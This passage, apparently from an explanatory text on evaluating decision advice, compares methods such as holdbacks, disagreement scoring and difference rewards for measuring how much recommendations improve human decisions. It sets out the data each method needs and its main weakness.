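The choice of method depends mainly on what an organisation can record. Combining methods can expose errors that a single method would miss. If people's first answers are right 65% of the time, but decisions in a holdback, where people get no advice, are right 70% of the time, people are probably giving careless first answers because they expect advice.

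| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring disagreements | Initial judgment, recommendation, final decision and the right answer | Mistakes corrected minus mistakes caused | Careless first answers, or reluctance to change them |
| Holdback | Random withholding of advice, and outcomes measured the same way in both groups | Average contribution, including effects on checking and timing | Needs many cases, and some people go without useful advice |
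| Difference reward | Initial judgment and the outcomes of both options, or a baseline the advice can't affect | Contribution of each recommendation | The adviser may weaken people's own judgment over time |
| Selective advice | Past initial judgments with known outcomes, and ideally how people responded to advice | Expected contribution before the adviser speaks | Can reward persuasive wording |
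| Recommending by effect | Behaviour with and without recommendations, plus a holdback or the probability of each recommendation | Purchases or streams that the recommendation causes | Noisy when the site rarely shows, or rarely withholds, an item |
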